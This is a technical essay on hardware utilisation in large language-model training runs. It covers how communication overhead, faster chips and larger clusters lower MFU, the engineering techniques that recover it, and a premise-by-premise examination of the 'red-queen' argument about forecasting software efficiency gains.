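Utilisation can fall when a developer switches to faster chips, even if the number of chips stays the same. When Fernandez and colleagues ran the same workload on A100s and H100s, using the best combination of methods for each, MFU fell from 59.67% on the A100s to 40.77% on the H100s. The H100's useful speed was about 404 TFLOP/s, compared with 186 for the A100. That is 2.2 times as fast, although the H100's peak speed is 3.2 times as high.

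They attribute the fall to a 12.83% increase in exposed communication, because arithmetic had sped up more than the links. This increase can explain only part of the fall. Even if exposed communication took up an additional 12.83 percentage points of each step, MFU would have fallen only to between 47% and 52%, assuming the GPUs were equally efficient while computing. Memory speed also rose less than arithmetic speed, and software for the H100 was still improving quickly. Patel and Nishball report 54% for later tests, which suggests that much of the difference was temporary.

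Changing the number format isolates the effect of faster arithmetic better, because the chips and links stay the same. In the tests of the 70-billion-parameter model, training in FP8 was 1.40 times as fast as in BF16 on 64 H100s, but only 1.32 times as fast on 2,048. Between those sizes, MFU fell by 1.5% in BF16 and by 7% in FP8, from 38.1% to 35.5% of the 8-bit peak. Each replica had the same work at both sizes, so the additional loss must come from the larger number of replicas. Faster arithmetic left less time to hide the communication between them.

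### How arithmetic and link speeds have grown

Fernandez and colleagues list the speeds of three generations of NVIDIA hardware. The table converts their link speeds to one-way speeds per GPU and adds the GB300, the chip used in both Beam's training and Fan and colleagues' tests. The last two rows divide peak arithmetic speed by link speed, so a higher number means a chip must do more arithmetic with each byte it receives to avoid waiting.

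| | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 2,000 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Link inside the high-bandwidth domain (GB/s) | 150 | 300 | 450 | 900 |
| Network link (GB/s) | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 50–100 |
| GPUs per domain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| FLOP per byte, inside the domain | 830 | 1,040 | 2,200 | 2,500 |
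| FLOP per byte, network | 10,000 | 12,500 | 19,800 | 22,500–45,000 |

The biggest imbalance arose from the A100 to the H100, when arithmetic became 3.2 times as fast but links inside a server became only 1.5 times as fast and the network twice as fast. From the H100 to the GB300, arithmetic became 2.3 times as fast, memory 2.4 times and links inside the domain twice. Network speed depends on what the buyer installs. The 100 GB/s link in Fan and colleagues' cluster nearly keeps pace with the gain in arithmetic, whereas Beam's 50 GB/s link is no faster than an H100's.

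These ratios are for 16-bit arithmetic, and developers increasingly use smaller formats. According to *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024), a rack of 72 GB200s, the GB300's predecessor, has a 4-bit peak of 720,000 TFLOP/s for dense matrices. That is 10,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, five times the H100's 8-bit peak. Smaller formats also shrink some of the data that chips must exchange. Fan and colleagues' software can send weights in 8 or 4 bits, but still sends gradients in 16 or 32.

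Utilisation has not followed these ratios closely. Between the V100 and the A100, arithmetic sped up more than the links did, yet Fernandez and colleagues measured higher utilisation on the A100, because its software was better optimised. Communication was already a large overhead when chips were slower. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), Coleman, Kang and colleagues examined entries to two training competitions. The entries used up to 640 processors, and many of those that ran on several machines spent more than half their time on communication.

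### The effect of 72-chip domains

As with TPU pods, larger domains make it easier to overlap the gradient exchange with computation. If each domain holds one complete copy of a model and its chips divide the gradients equally, the domain needs about as many tokens per step as the network's FLOP-per-byte ratio to achieve this overlap. For a server with 8 H100s at peak speed, that is 19,800 tokens, or about 2,500 per GPU. For 72 GB300s, it is 22,500 to 45,000 tokens, or about 310 to 630 per GPU.

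By this measure, the larger domains have more than reversed the trend. To hide the exchange, a cluster of GB300s needs a batch a ninth to an eighteenth the size of the one needed by an H100 cluster with the same total speed. An H100 cluster can get a similar benefit by spreading each replica over many servers, as Meta did with 128 GPUs per replica. But then some of the more frequent exchanges within a replica must use the slow network, and a long pipeline adds idle time.

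Gherghescu and colleagues modelled a much larger, hypothetical data centre with 1.67 million GB200s, training models with about 100 trillion parameters. With fast links inside each rack, they calculate that exposed communication takes 5% of each step for a dense model and 20% for an MoE model. If those links were only as fast as the network between racks, the figures would exceed 40% and 75%. They assume that the GPUs always compute at their 4-bit peak and that the network has no congestion, and they leave out idle time at the start and end of each pipeline. The absolute figures are uncertain as a result, but the increase with slower links shows how much such a design depends on the fast ones.

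A large domain can remove a bottleneck, but software and model design still determine how much of the chip's speed a developer gets. Fan and colleagues reached 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU on 12,288 GPUs, which is 47% of the GB300's 16-bit peak, but 8-bit arithmetic raised that figure. Beam's MFU was only 21% with domains of the same size. Fan and colleagues did not train the same model on H100s, so their test does not show whether utilisation rose or fell from the H100 to the GB300.

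Large domains also took time to become usable. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had completed a large training run on racks of 72 GB200s, because the software was immature and the copper connections inside the racks often failed. By late 2026, Reflection had trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s in such racks.

### Clusters of more than 30,000 chips

No developer has published the MFU of a completed language-model run on more than about 32,000 chips. The closest measurement comes from *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023), which describes test runs on 50,944 TPU v5e chips in 199 pods of 256. Each pod held a complete copy of a model with 16 to 128 billion parameters, and the pods averaged their gradients over the data-centre network.

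The whole cluster reached 5.32 × 10¹⁸ operations per second using 8-bit integers for part of the arithmetic. That is 53% of its 16-bit peak and 27% of its 8-bit peak. A single pod had reached an MFU of 66.86% in BF16, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the number formats differ. Some obstacles had little to do with communication between chips. With 64 or more pods, for example, reading training data from storage slowed the job until engineers changed how the machines loaded it.

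The number of chips makes this test look larger than it was. A TPU v5e has a fifth of an H100's peak speed, so the cluster had the computing capacity of only about 10,000 H100s. The same issue arises with two scientific models. *AERIS* (2025) reports a weak-scaling efficiency of 95% for a weather model on 10,080 six-GPU machines of the Aurora supercomputer. *ORBIT-2* (2025) reports a strong-scaling efficiency of 92–98% for climate models of various sizes when going from 512 to 32,768 GPUs. But in their largest configurations, AERIS did about 170 TFLOP/s per GPU and ORBIT-2 about 55. A GB300 in Fan and colleagues' test did about 6 times as much as the former and 19 times as much as the latter, which leaves correspondingly less time to exchange data for each FLOP. Weather and climate models also have different communication patterns from language models.

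Companies are preparing for larger language-model runs. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a network protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft have deployed for single jobs on 100,000 or more GPUs. Because acceptable performance and uptime are harder to achieve at that size, the protocol sends data along many paths and routes around failed links. Meta built its communication software for clusters of the same size. Si and colleagues report that it shortened training steps for Llama 4 by up to 12% compared with NVIDIA's standard library, so communication must have taken up at least that share of step time in some configurations. The amount of exposed communication that remained can't be calculated from this relative gain.

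The largest published tests differ less in total useful speed than in chip count. AERIS reached 10.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on about 60,000 GPUs, and Fan and colleagues reached 13.0 × 10¹⁸ on 12,288. Llama 4 Behemoth's training ran at 390 TFLOP/s on each of about 32,000 GPUs, or 12.5 × 10¹⁸ in total. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s would reach 106 × 10¹⁸ if it matched the speed per chip in Fan and colleagues' test, about eight times the highest of these figures.

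## How engineers win utilisation back

Software alone can raise utilisation substantially. Some techniques shorten communication or hide it behind computation, and others cut the time that chips spend idle or on work that does not count towards MFU. Many leave the model's mathematics unchanged, so engineers can test them without training a model to the end. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and finds that nine needed almost no training compute. Such tests can still need a lot of hardware. The experiments that introduced ZeRO, a form of sharded data parallelism, used GPUs with a combined peak of 50,000 TFLOP/s, equal to 400 V100s.

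### Placement on the fastest links

Engineers keep the most frequent exchanges inside a high-bandwidth domain. When data has to leave it, they can avoid sending the same data over the slow network repeatedly. DeepSeek's GPUs had 160 GB/s of bandwidth inside a server but only 50 GB/s between servers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model sends each token to eight experts on at most four servers. A GPU sends one copy to each of those servers, and the receiving GPU forwards it to the right experts over the fast links. If the eight experts were on eight different servers, the network would carry twice as much data.

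Splitting a layer across every GPU in a domain is not always best. In a benchmark of GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter design on H100s, engineers split each layer across four of the eight GPUs in a server. According to Patel and Nishball, an eight-way split would have cut one dimension of the matrix multiplications from 3,072 to 1,536, and smaller multiplications use the chip less efficiently. DeepSeek saved enough memory in other ways to avoid tensor parallelism altogether.

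### Transfers that start early

Chips can hide a transfer only if they start it before they need the result. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, describe how ByteDance's engineers did this for three kinds of parallelism and give the gain from each on 256 A100s:

- **Data parallelism:** Chips overlap the exchange of weights and gradients with computation, one group of layers at a time. The first fetch of weights has no earlier computation to hide behind, so it runs while the chips load training data. This raised MFU by 1.5 percentage points.
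- **Pipeline parallelism:** Training software often ties a chip's sending to its receiving, so the slower of the two delays the other. Separating them lets a chip start computing when its input arrives, while its own output is still on the way to the next stage. The gain was 2.5 points.
- **Tensor parallelism:** Splitting large multiplications into chunks, so that chips exchange one chunk while they compute another, gained 2.2 points.

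Expert parallelism's communication is harder to hide because the next computation needs the tokens in transit. In DeepSeek-V3's training, communication took about as long as computation, so running them one after the other would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time. DeepSeek instead processed two micro-batches at once, one in the forward pass and the other in the backward pass, so that the chip could compute for one while the other's tokens travelled to their experts.

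### Pipelines with less idle time

Pipeline stages sit idle at the beginning and end of each step. Narayanan and colleagues shortened these gaps by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, which raised throughput by at least 10% in their tests.

*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to fill most of the remaining gaps. In the backward pass, a chip computes two gradients for each layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights. The previous stage needs only the input gradient, so the chip can compute and send that first and leave the weight gradient until it would otherwise be idle.

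If the forward pass takes time *F*, the input gradient takes *B* and the weight gradient takes *W*, a standard pipeline schedule with *p* stages leaves each chip idle for (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B* + *W*) per step. Postponing the weight gradients reduces this to (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B* − *W*), which is a third of the original idle time if *F*, *B* and *W* are equal. A chip with memory for about twice as many activations can also start more forward passes early, which reduces the idle time to (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B* − 2*W*), or zero if the three times are equal.

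The remaining obstacle was that all pipeline stages normally wait for a check on the combined gradients, such as whether they are too large, before the optimizer updates the weights. The check rarely changes anything, so Qi and colleagues let each stage update its weights immediately and undo the update if the check later fails.

They tested a 28-billion-parameter model on 32 A100s, with 32 stages and 96 micro-batches:

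| Schedule | Idle share of step (calculated) | Speed relative to standard | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 1.00 | 43 GB |
| Several groups of layers per chip | 15% | 1.08 | 58 GB |
| Postponed weight gradients, similar memory | 14% | 1.14 | 44 GB |
| Postponed weight gradients, more memory | 0.4% | 1.30 | 74 GB |

A later version gives each chip two groups of layers, one from each half of the model, and was 23% faster than the standard schedule with nearly the same memory. With 256 micro-batches instead of 96, the advantage of the fastest schedule in the table fell from 30% to 14%, because the standard schedule is idle less when there are more micro-batches. These schedules therefore help most when a large cluster leaves each replica with few micro-batches.

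DeepSeek's DualPipe also postpones weight gradients, and it feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. Suppose *F*, *B* and *W* each take one unit of time and overlapping two micro-batches takes as long as computing both. For the 16 stages DeepSeek used, its formulas give 45 units of idle time with a standard schedule, 15 with postponed weight gradients alone and 14 with DualPipe. DualPipe's main benefit is therefore that it hides the exchange of tokens between experts. It requires two copies of the parameters on each chip, but DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs, so the second copy took little memory.

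### Fused kernels

A GPU runs a separate small program, called a kernel, for each operation. Between kernels it often writes results to its main memory and reads them back, which may leave the arithmetic units idle. Fusing several operations into one kernel keeps the data on the chip.

FlashAttention is the best-known example. Attention produces a large table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, and earlier software stored the whole table in main memory. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks that fit in the chip's fast internal memory and never stores the full table, but the result is mathematically the same. At ByteDance, switching to the improved FlashAttention-2 and fusing several smaller operations raised MFU by 1.7 percentage points.

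Short kernels also leave the GPU waiting, because the server's CPU has to launch each one. For the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA recorded the whole training step in advance so that the GPU could run it without waiting for the CPU. Together with new fused kernels, this made training at least 8% faster for DeepSeek-V3 and 93% faster for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. Smaller models have shorter kernels, so launch delays probably took up more of each GPT-OSS-20B step.

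The optimizer can waste time too. With Muon, an optimizer that processes whole matrices at once, GPUs that share a matrix may all repeat the same calculation. Fan and colleagues divided this work among the GPUs, which raised throughput by 55% on 256 GPUs and by 15% on 1,024, where each GPU had fewer matrices to update.

### Communication that uses less of the chip

DeepSeek wrote its own communication kernels to leave more of each GPU's processors free for arithmetic, but it still had to reserve 20 of the 132 processors on each H800 (about 15%) for communication. It asked chip makers to move this work to separate hardware.

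Network switches can take over some of the work of combining gradients. Fan and colleagues used the switches inside each domain to add up gradients, so the GPUs no longer had to receive every version and do the addition themselves. In tests on 256 and 512 GPUs, throughput rose by 4–5% and each GPU needed 20–24% less memory.

Sending data in fewer bits shortens the transfer itself. During training, DeepSeek-V3 sends tokens to their experts in 8 bits but returns the results in 16, because the return step is more sensitive to rounding. This cuts traffic by about a quarter compared with using 16 bits in both directions.

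### MegaScale and Megatron-LM on the same cluster

ByteDance built MegaScale on top of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and compared the two on a 175-billion-parameter model, using the same A100 cluster and batch sizes.

| GPUs | Batch (sequences) | Megatron-LM MFU | MegaScale MFU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 53.0% | 65.3% | 1.23 |
| 1,024 | 768 | 44.7% | 59.0% | 1.32 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 48.7% | 59.1% | 1.21 |
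| 12,288 | 6,144 | 41.2% | 55.2% | 1.34 |

On 12,288 GPUs, MegaScale would need 1.75 days to train the model on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2.37 days for Megatron-LM. Jiang and colleagues also added the changes one at a time on 256 GPUs, starting with a batch of 256 sequences:

| Change | MFU afterwards | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 47.7% | |
| Attention and feed-forward parts of each layer run in parallel | 52.3% | 4.6 |
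| Attention limited to a window of nearby tokens | 53.3% | 1.0 |
| Overlap for tensor parallelism | 55.5% | 2.2 |
| Overlap for pipeline parallelism | 58.0% | 2.5 |
| Overlap for data parallelism | 59.5% | 1.5 |
| FlashAttention-2 and fused kernels | 61.2% | 1.7 |
| Faster data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| Batch three times as large, with a different optimizer | 65.3% | 3.0 |

Only part of the total gain comes from systems engineering. The first two changes alter the model itself. Jiang and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model with these changes learned about as well as the original, but a developer who wants the original design can't use them. The last step triples the batch size, which also raises Megatron-LM's MFU from 47.7% to 53.0%. The steps in between made training 17% faster, adding six points of MFU from overlap and three from kernels and other fixes.

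MegaScale's 65.3% appears in both tables, so the comparison with Megatron-LM seems to include the changes to the model. If those changes helped as much on 12,288 GPUs as on 256, where they raised the speed by about 12%, MegaScale's 34% advantage would fall to about 20% without them.

Some problems appeared only in large runs. About 0.5% of the machines were noticeably slow, and removing them raised MFU by about 0.7%. In other runs, MFU fell gradually even though the computation in each step took as long as before. The engineers found that GPUs were starting the last gradient exchange at increasingly different times, so all of them had to wait for the latest one. One cause was irregularly timed garbage collection, in which software clears memory it no longer needs. After they changed or removed the code responsible, MFU stayed stable.

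### Generalized tensor parallelism

Fan and colleagues' generalized tensor parallelism reduces the waiting that sharded data parallelism causes. Existing software often fetches the weights for a whole block of layers together, so the first multiplication in a block waits for weights that only later ones need. Generalized tensor parallelism schedules transfers for each multiplication separately. In a test with a shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 256 GB300s, 20% of the time spent fetching weights in the backward pass did not overlap with computation, compared with 80% for Megatron-FSDP, and training was 25% faster.

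To measure what each scheduling change contributed, the engineers removed the changes from the finished software, first individually and then all together. They ran the tests on shortened versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and NVIDIA's 2-trillion-parameter model. Each expert in these models performs two multiplications, one after the other.

| Change removed | Loss of speed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Loss of speed, NVIDIA's 2T model |
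|---|---|---|
| Separate queues for the two expert multiplications, with weights requested one MoE layer ahead | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Each multiplication waits only for its own weights | 15.7% | 2.7% |
| One transfer for all the experts' weights that a multiplication needs | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| All three | 19.8% | 5.9% |

The individual losses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro add up to 36%, but removing all three changes together causes a loss of only 20%, because the changes partly eliminate the same waiting time. NVIDIA's model probably lost less because each of its experts received 25% more tokens, which gave the chips more arithmetic to do during each transfer.

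Fan and colleagues also compared their software with a tuned combination of pipeline, data and expert parallelism. On 256 to 1,024 GPUs, their software trained the shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast. Most of the advantage came from avoiding an unbalanced pipeline. The last of the four stages had 20% more computation than the average, so the others had to wait for it. The first stage spent 29% of each step waiting or transferring data between stages, whereas a perfectly balanced pipeline would have been idle for 4.5%. The new software had no stages to balance, but it still spent 8% of each step waiting for weights to be fetched and 5% waiting for gradients to be combined.

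The gain depends on spare memory and batch size. Each system ran at its best setting, which was two sequences at a time for the new software and one for the pipeline, so the new software used 29–48% more memory. With one sequence at a time, it was slower than the pipeline, at 601 TFLOP/s per GPU compared with 743. Increasing the batch size eightfold reduced the new software's advantage from 26% to 16%. A better-balanced pipeline might have narrowed the gap further, since NVIDIA's MLPerf engineers reduced the imbalance to less than 1% for DeepSeek-V3.

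### The same H100s over a year

Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 benchmark comes closest to a controlled test of software progress. They ran the same model on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software, always with 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step.

| Number format | MFU, January 2024 | MFU, December 2024 | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 34% | 54% | 57% |
| 8-bit | 29.5% | 39.5% | 34% |

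Patel and Nishball attribute the gain to better fused kernels and to collectives that use fewer of the GPU's processors, among other improvements. At a fixed price per GPU-hour, the cost of 8-bit training fell from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens.

But the starting point was low. A model of the same size had already reached 51% on A100s in 2022, so much of the 16-bit gain brought the H100 up to the utilisation engineers had achieved on its predecessor. The 8-bit format gained less. It was about 1.7 times as fast as the 16-bit format in January and 1.5 times as fast in December.

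Progress then appears to have slowed. Between November 2024 and April 2025, training of Llama 3 8B on H100s became only slightly faster. This evidence is weaker, because the period was shorter and the model much smaller, with no tensor or pipeline parallelism to improve. But one would expect a slowdown if engineers had already made the easiest improvements.

### Blackwell chips in MLPerf Training

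MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* benchmark measures how quickly a system trains a model to a set quality. Faster times do not necessarily mean higher utilisation, because companies can also add chips or change the number format. In the November 2025 results, NVIDIA's fastest time for Llama 3.1 405B was 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs. By June 2026, the best time was 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. Total GPU time rose by about 13%, so the improvement came from using more GPUs.

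Results with equal numbers of GPUs are more informative. According to NVIDIA, the same model trained up to 1.4 times as fast on 512 GB200s in the November 2025 round as in the previous one. But NVIDIA had switched from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak throughput. The speedup combines the effects of the new format and better software, and the format alone could account for it. Utilisation, measured against the peak of the format used, probably fell. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page reports that the largest entries became 2.7 times as fast with twice as many GPUs, which works out to a similar gain of about 1.35 times per GPU.

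A test outside the official competition comes closer to isolating software. In three months, NVIDIA's updates raised the speed of DeepSeek-V3 training on GB300s from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU, an increase of 27%. NVIDIA's specification for GB300 racks gives a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU, somewhat higher than the 2,250 used for Beam's MFU. The new speed is about 66% of that peak, but only 33% of the 8-bit peak. NVIDIA gives separate gains for several of the improvements it made for the June 2026 round:

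| Improvement | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|
| Fused kernels and steps recorded in advance | More than 8% |
| Better overlap of the token exchange between experts | 8% |
| Faster routing and delivery of tokens | 5% |
| Better balance between pipeline stages | 4% |

Multiplied together, these gains also come to about 27%. They are not all from software in the narrow sense, because the better balance came partly from moving the model's output layer to 8 bits. NVIDIA also moved much of the attention calculation from 16 to 8 bits but does not say how much this helped. The other improvements already account for the whole increase, so either this gain was small or some of the gains overlap. The breakdown is NVIDIA's own. MLCommons publishes companies' explanations of their entries in its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), but notes that they do not reflect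 its views.

### Why 100% is out of reach

A chip reaches its peak throughput only if all its arithmetic units work constantly at full speed. Even a large matrix multiplication falls short, because the chip has to load data, the matrices rarely divide evenly among its processors, and the chip may slow down to stay within its power limit. MegaScale's 65.3% and the 66.9% Google measured on a single TPU pod are averages over whole training steps, which include other work, so the multiplications alone must have run at more than about two-thirds of peak.

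Small matrix multiplications achieve lower utilisation. In Qi and colleagues' tests, processing two sequences at a time instead of one made training 6–10% faster for their two larger models. The number format can also add work. The H800 rounds running sums too coarsely in 8-bit multiplications, so DeepSeek regularly moved partial sums to more precise units, and moving them limited efficiency.

Training also involves work other than matrix multiplication. In a test of a shortened DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s, Fan and colleagues' software processed 8,192 tokens per GPU in about 0.92 seconds. Normalisation, conversion between number formats and other simple operations took 0.13 seconds of this, or about 15%. If matrix multiplications filled the remaining 85% and ran at 80% of peak, MFU would be 68% even with no exposed communication. Reserving processors for communication, as DeepSeek did, would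 lower it further.

For the same reason, speeding up one part of a step has a limited effect on the whole. If a part takes a fraction *f* of the step and becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

NVIDIA made the kernels that route tokens to experts five times as fast, but this and related changes sped up training by only 5%. A fivefold speedup of kernels that took 6% of each training step would be enough to explain that gain. Similarly, if exposed communication takes up 10% of a step, removing all of it makes training at most 11% faster and raises an MFU of 40% to about 44%.

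Each improvement also makes the remaining delays a larger share of the training step's duration. NVIDIA's engineers found that imbalances between pipeline stages became more noticeable as individual kernels got faster.

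## The red-queen argument, premise by premise

Engineers have repeatedly made training much faster on the same chips, yet Beam's utilisation in 2026 was about the same as in Megatron-LM's largest test in 2019. According to the red-queen argument, larger clusters and faster chips keep lowering utilisation, and much of the engineers' work goes into raising it again. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

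### The exchange behind the argument

The argument took shape in the LessWrong exchange of February 2026. Byrnes estimated the gain from system optimisations at up to 20×, while the commenter estimated it at about 2×. The commenter wrote that most optimisation work at scale "is treading water against communication overhead", and added that tripling the speed of attention speeds up only one part of a training step and that many other optimisations help only when a finished model generates text.

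Byrnes took up the idea in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and separated two comparisons. The first holds the hardware and training setup fixed. Byrnes keeps the 20× gain over a hasty first version, and guesses that a gain of about 3× might remain many months later, after engineers have made some of the easiest improvements. The second follows a company from year to year as it moves to more and faster chips, and Byrnes expects utilisation to stay about level.

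Engineers can make large efficiency gains every year without raising utilisation from one year to the next. Suppose a company builds a new cluster every year, starts training on it at 15% utilisation and reaches 45% by the end of the year. Its engineers triple efficiency three times in three years, but utilisation ends each year at 45%. The three gains can't be multiplied to give 27×, because even 100% utilisation is only 6.7 times the starting value. Byrnes uses the same ceiling to reject the idea that optimisations could keep contributing a factor of 10 every two years.

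### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Utilisation in large training runs has stayed roughly level.
2. With unchanged software, it would have fallen as clusters grew and chips sped up.
3. Efficiency work made up the difference.
4. Engineers must therefore keep doing such work to hold utilisation level.
5. Forecasters should not multiply the gains from this work by the growth of training compute, because that growth already includes them.

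### What level utilisation implies

Utilisation has stayed only roughly level, between about 21% and 55%, and even a perfectly level record could not by itself show that anything was pushing utilisation down. Two developers could both report 40% every year for different reasons. One might drop to 30% whenever it expands its cluster and then recover the loss through efficiency work, while the other loses nothing when it expands and does no efficiency work. The red-queen argument would apply only to the first developer.

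Engineers have measured large gains in utilisation on fixed hardware. During 2024, for example, new software raised the 16-bit MFU of a GPT-3 benchmark on 128 H100s from 34% to 54%. Three years of such gains without any losses would have taken utilisation to about 130%. If engineers keep finding large improvements and utilisation stays level, something must be cancelling them.

New chips, sparser models and longer sequences can also lower MFU, so a decline need not come from cluster growth. Some of the measured gains may have come from fixing unusually poor early software, in which case they would overstate how fast software must improve to keep MFU steady.

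### Old software on new clusters

An engineer could test whether utilisation would have fallen with unchanged software by training a current model, at a current batch size, on a new cluster with an old version of the software, and comparing the utilisation with that of the latest version. Several experiments come close to this.

In ByteDance's comparison, Megatron-LM kept 85% of its MFU when the cluster grew from 3,072 to 12,288 A100s with the same batch size, and the newer MegaScale kept 93%. In Narayanan and colleagues' comparison, utilisation halved between 768 and 1,536 GPUs with sharded data parallelism alone, which is a simpler method. But neither comparison used software from several years earlier, and both kept the batch size fixed, whereas a developer with a larger cluster would often increase it.

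The closest evidence on faster chips is the GPT-3 benchmark. Utilisation started at 34% on H100s, well below the 51% that a model of the same size had reached on A100s in 2022. This fits the argument's prediction of a fall followed by a recovery, although the A100 test used different software and half as many GPUs.

Measured losses also give a rough estimate of how far utilisation would have fallen. Clusters doubled in size about six times between Megatron-LM's 512 GPUs and Llama 4's 32,000. The table starts at 40% utilisation and applies a constant loss per doubling.

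| Conditions in which engineers measured the loss | Loss per doubling | Utilisation after six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2-trillion-parameter model, batch grows with the cluster | 1% | 38% |
| Large models with a fixed batch | 7–8% | 24–26% |
| Megatron-FSDP on 256 to 1,024 GPUs | 11% | 20% |

On these figures, growth in cluster size over six years would have required between almost no efficiency work and a doubling of efficiency. The true figure could be higher, because all these tests used recent software and because, with a fixed batch, the loss per doubling increases as each chip's share of the work shrinks. A developer that could enlarge the batch at every expansion would have been near the top of the table.

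Some training runs would have been impossible without certain improvements. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), describes much of the work on parallelism and FlashAttention as enabling, because it allows developers to train models that would otherwise be impractical. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) similarly concludes that model and systems research has largely removed obstacles to using more compute, such as unstable training and a lack of memory or bandwidth. Llama 3.1 405B could not have been trained on H100s without some way to split the model, so there is no utilisation figure to compare with Meta's 38–43%.

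### Other reasons why utilisation held up

Chip makers and model developers, as well as software engineers, helped reduce these losses. Chip makers enlarged high-bandwidth domains from 8 GPUs to 72, which greatly reduced the batch size needed to hide gradient exchanges. Developers trained larger models on larger batches, which gave each chip more arithmetic per step without software changes.

The claim that efficiency work made up the difference is therefore easier to defend if that work includes network engineering, chip design and the choice of model and batch size. If it includes only training software, the evidence clearly shows that better software recovered part of the loss, but the published MFU figures don't show how much.

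Developers also choose their utilisation to some extent. When Meta doubled its cluster for Llama 3.1 from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, each GPU became 7% slower, but the whole cluster became 1.86 times as fast, enough to cut a 100-day job to 54 days. A developer that wants to release a model before its competitors may accept this slowdown per GPU. It may also accept a lower MFU in exchange for a sparser model that learns more from each FLOP.

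This suggests a different explanation for level utilisation. Suppose a developer adds chips until utilisation falls to 40%. It reaches that point at 10,000 chips with its old software and at 20,000 with better software. Outsiders see 40% both times. Utilisation is level because the developer stops expanding at 40%, and the efficiency work determines how large the cluster becomes.

If efficiency work stopped, the red-queen account implies that utilisation would fall as clusters continued to grow. If developers instead have a minimum utilisation they will accept, clusters would grow more slowly and utilisation would hardly change. Internal records of the cluster sizes a developer considered and rejected could help distinguish these explanations. Both probably occur, since a developer short of time will tolerate a lower MFU than one short of money.

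### New chips without larger clusters

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that engineers have to optimise their software again whenever they change hardware. Using a new chip's features well is itself an optimisation, so hardware progress is hard to separate from software progress.

A benchmark result from NVIDIA illustrates both points. With 512 GPUs in each case, Llama 3.1 405B trained 2.2 times as fast on GB200s as on the previous generation, and NVIDIA attributes part of the speedup to its software. The GB200's 8-bit peak is about 2.5 times the H100's. If both systems used 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation was about an eighth lower on the GB200s, despite the equal number of GPUs, the larger high-bandwidth domains and NVIDIA's own software tuning.

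A rough calculation can compare how larger clusters and new chips affect utilisation. Suppose the number of chips grows by 1.7× per year and each doubling lowers utilisation by 7.5%, while a new chip generation arrives every two years and initially lowers it by a third, as the H100 did in the GPT-3 tests. Larger clusters would then reduce utilisation by about 6% a year and new chips by about 18%. To hold utilisation level, engineers would have to make training about 1.3 times as efficient every year, and most of that work would go into adapting to new chips. The result depends heavily on the assumed one-third loss, which did not occur in every generation. Fernandez and colleagues measured higher utilisation on the A100 than on the V100.

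The work is therefore necessary only while the setup keeps changing. Software does not wear out, so a developer that kept the same chips, cluster and model design could stop optimising and still keep most of its utilisation. If clusters stopped growing but chips kept improving, much of the work would still be needed. At most, the argument shows that developers that keep moving to faster chips and larger clusters will probably need further efficiency work, in software or elsewhere, to avoid losing utilisation.

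### Counting the same gain twice

The conclusion about forecasts rests on arithmetic, so it holds even if the treadmill is slow. Byrnes gives the example of a company that trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The additional communication lowers utilisation to 40%, and the company's engineers bring it back to 60%. Byrnes does not say how many chips the company buys. If it doubles a cluster of 10,000, the figures are:

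| | Chips | Utilisation | Useful compute per day (original cluster = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 10,000 | 60% | 1 |
| Larger cluster, old software | 20,000 | 40% | 1.33 |
| Larger cluster, improved software | 20,000 | 60% | 2 |

The additional chips alone multiply useful compute by 2 × 40/60 = 1.33. The software then multiplies it by 60/40 = 1.5, for a total factor of 1.33 × 1.5 = 2.

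A forecaster who instead gets 3× by multiplying the doubling in training compute by the 1.5× gain from better software would count the software gain twice, because compute would not have doubled without it. For 20,000 chips to do three times the original work, they would have to run at 90% utilisation.

How the credit is divided between software and chips also depends on which software and cluster the forecaster uses as the baseline. Most of the software improvement comes from removing communication delays that the original cluster hardly had. If the engineers had installed the new software on that cluster first, it might have raised utilisation only from 60% to 62%. The total gain would still be 2×, but software would get credit for 1.03× and the additional chips for 1.94×.

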